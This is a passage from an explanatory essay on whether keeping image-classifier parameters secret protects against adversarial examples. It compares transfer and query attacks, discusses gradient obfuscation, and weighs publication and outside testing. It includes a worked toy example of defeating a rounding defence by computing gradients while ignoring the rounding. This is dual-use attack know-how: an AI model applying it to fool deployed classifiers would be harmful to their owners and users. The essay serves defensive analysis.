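Hiding the parameters of undefended CIFAR-10 models achieves almost nothing, because the best transfer attack succeeds nearly every time without them. On ImageNet, hiding the parameters lowers the error rate under attack by nearly 30 percentage points for undefended models and roughly 15 for defended ones. Both reductions are dozens of times larger than the 0.34 points from hiding whether the model is defended.

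Making a model more robust protects it better than secrecy does. A typical defended ImageNet model with public parameters mislabels about 50% of photographs in the worst case, while an undefended model with secret parameters mislabels 71% under the best transfer attack. The defended models lose about four points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The LINAC result suggests that a persistent attacker can close most of the gap. Rusu and colleagues combined four attacks on 23 surrogates and counted an image as a success if any attempt fooled the model. An attacker who copied this would need to send up to about 90 versions of each picture, still far fewer than a search would take. Having the parameters raised the success rate by only two points, or by seven when the limit applied to total distance instead. The attackers lacked the key in both cases, so full access might have added more.

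These attacks were all untargeted. Secrecy probably protects better against targeted attacks, since images made for a chosen label transfer much less often. The surrogates were also trained on the same public datasets as the targets, so a company with unusual private data might be safer than the models in the table. But the comparison leaves out attacks that query the target model. Square Attack succeeds on undefended ImageNet classifiers without the parameters, even when the attacker wants a particular label, so the 30-point difference mostly disappears for someone who can send a few thousand queries.

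### How secrecy can mislead the owner

Secrecy can also make a weak model look strong, even to the company that built it. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier from the first section rounds every pixel value to one decimal before calculating its weighted sum. A tiny change to the image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient fails. A tester who ran only that attack would report that the classifier was robust.

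But shifting each pixel by 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.66, 0.34), which rounds to (0.4, 0.7, 0.3). The weighted sum drops from 0.2 to −0.35 and the label becomes dog. Without the rounding, the same shift would have lowered the sum only to −0.13. The defence hides the gradient but makes this adversarial example more effective. An attacker can recover the direction by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient.

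Some defences hide or distort the gradient that attackers use to search for adversarial inputs, which researchers call obfuscating the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences after studying how each one interfered with the gradient. Rusu and colleagues later did the same with a defence that compresses images before classifying them. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 88.15% on ordinary images to 0.61% under attacks that accounted for the compression.

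The seven defences were public, so other people could find the mistake. A company with a secret defence has only its own testers and those it hires. These testers may be excellent, but Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily convince themselves that it works. They also report that other researchers quickly disproved most published defences, many of them by specialists.

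Block shuffling shows how much can depend on one outsider with a new idea. When Rusu and colleagues limited the total distance, all the existing attacks their rules allowed left the defended classifier 69% accurate. The trained front end reduced that to 0%. A tester who had stopped after the first round would have reported 69%, and if the defence had been secret, nobody outside the company could have corrected that figure.

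Customers can query a proprietary model, but failing to find an attack does not prove that the model is robust, because a better search may find one. Carlini and colleagues point out that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Customers who see only the model's outputs cannot run white-box attacks, which are the stronger test.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that an owner may keep a model's parameters secret, but they ask that a defence at least withstand an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. A company could meet this standard by publishing its method while keeping its parameters secret.

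Some researchers argue that a defence which only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. That is true, but a company may also care about the attacker's costs. If secrecy turns a single calculation into a search of 20,000 queries, the search costs money and gives the provider a chance to notice it. How much this helps depends on the attacker. A spammer may move on to an easier target, while someone hoping to steal millions will pay for the queries.

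### Publication cannot be undone

The best argument for keeping the parameters secret is that the owner can publish them later but can never take them back. If the company discovers a weakness after publication, it can repair its own service but not the downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can calculate exact gradients and search for attacks without query limits, fees or detection. The published model may also be a good surrogate for its successors, especially if the company reuses parts of it.

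An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys, but the only equivalent for a company that has published its model's parameters is to train a model different enough that the old attacks fail. Caution about publishing is therefore reasonable even when the benefit of secrecy is uncertain, provided the company does not count on the secret lasting.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for information about defences and tests. Publishing a defence cannot be undone and can help attackers adapt, but it lets other people discover that the defence does not work while the company still has time to replace it. In Swire's table, such information belongs under information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders and the owner has to decide whom to tell.

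A company can also give selected outsiders access to the parameters under contract and ask them to attack the model as hard as they can. These testers could run the white-box tests that customers cannot, and the company could publish the results without the parameters. Any tester with a copy could leak it, so the company would do better to have them work on its own machines. Customers would still have to trust the testers, but they would no longer depend only on the company's claims.
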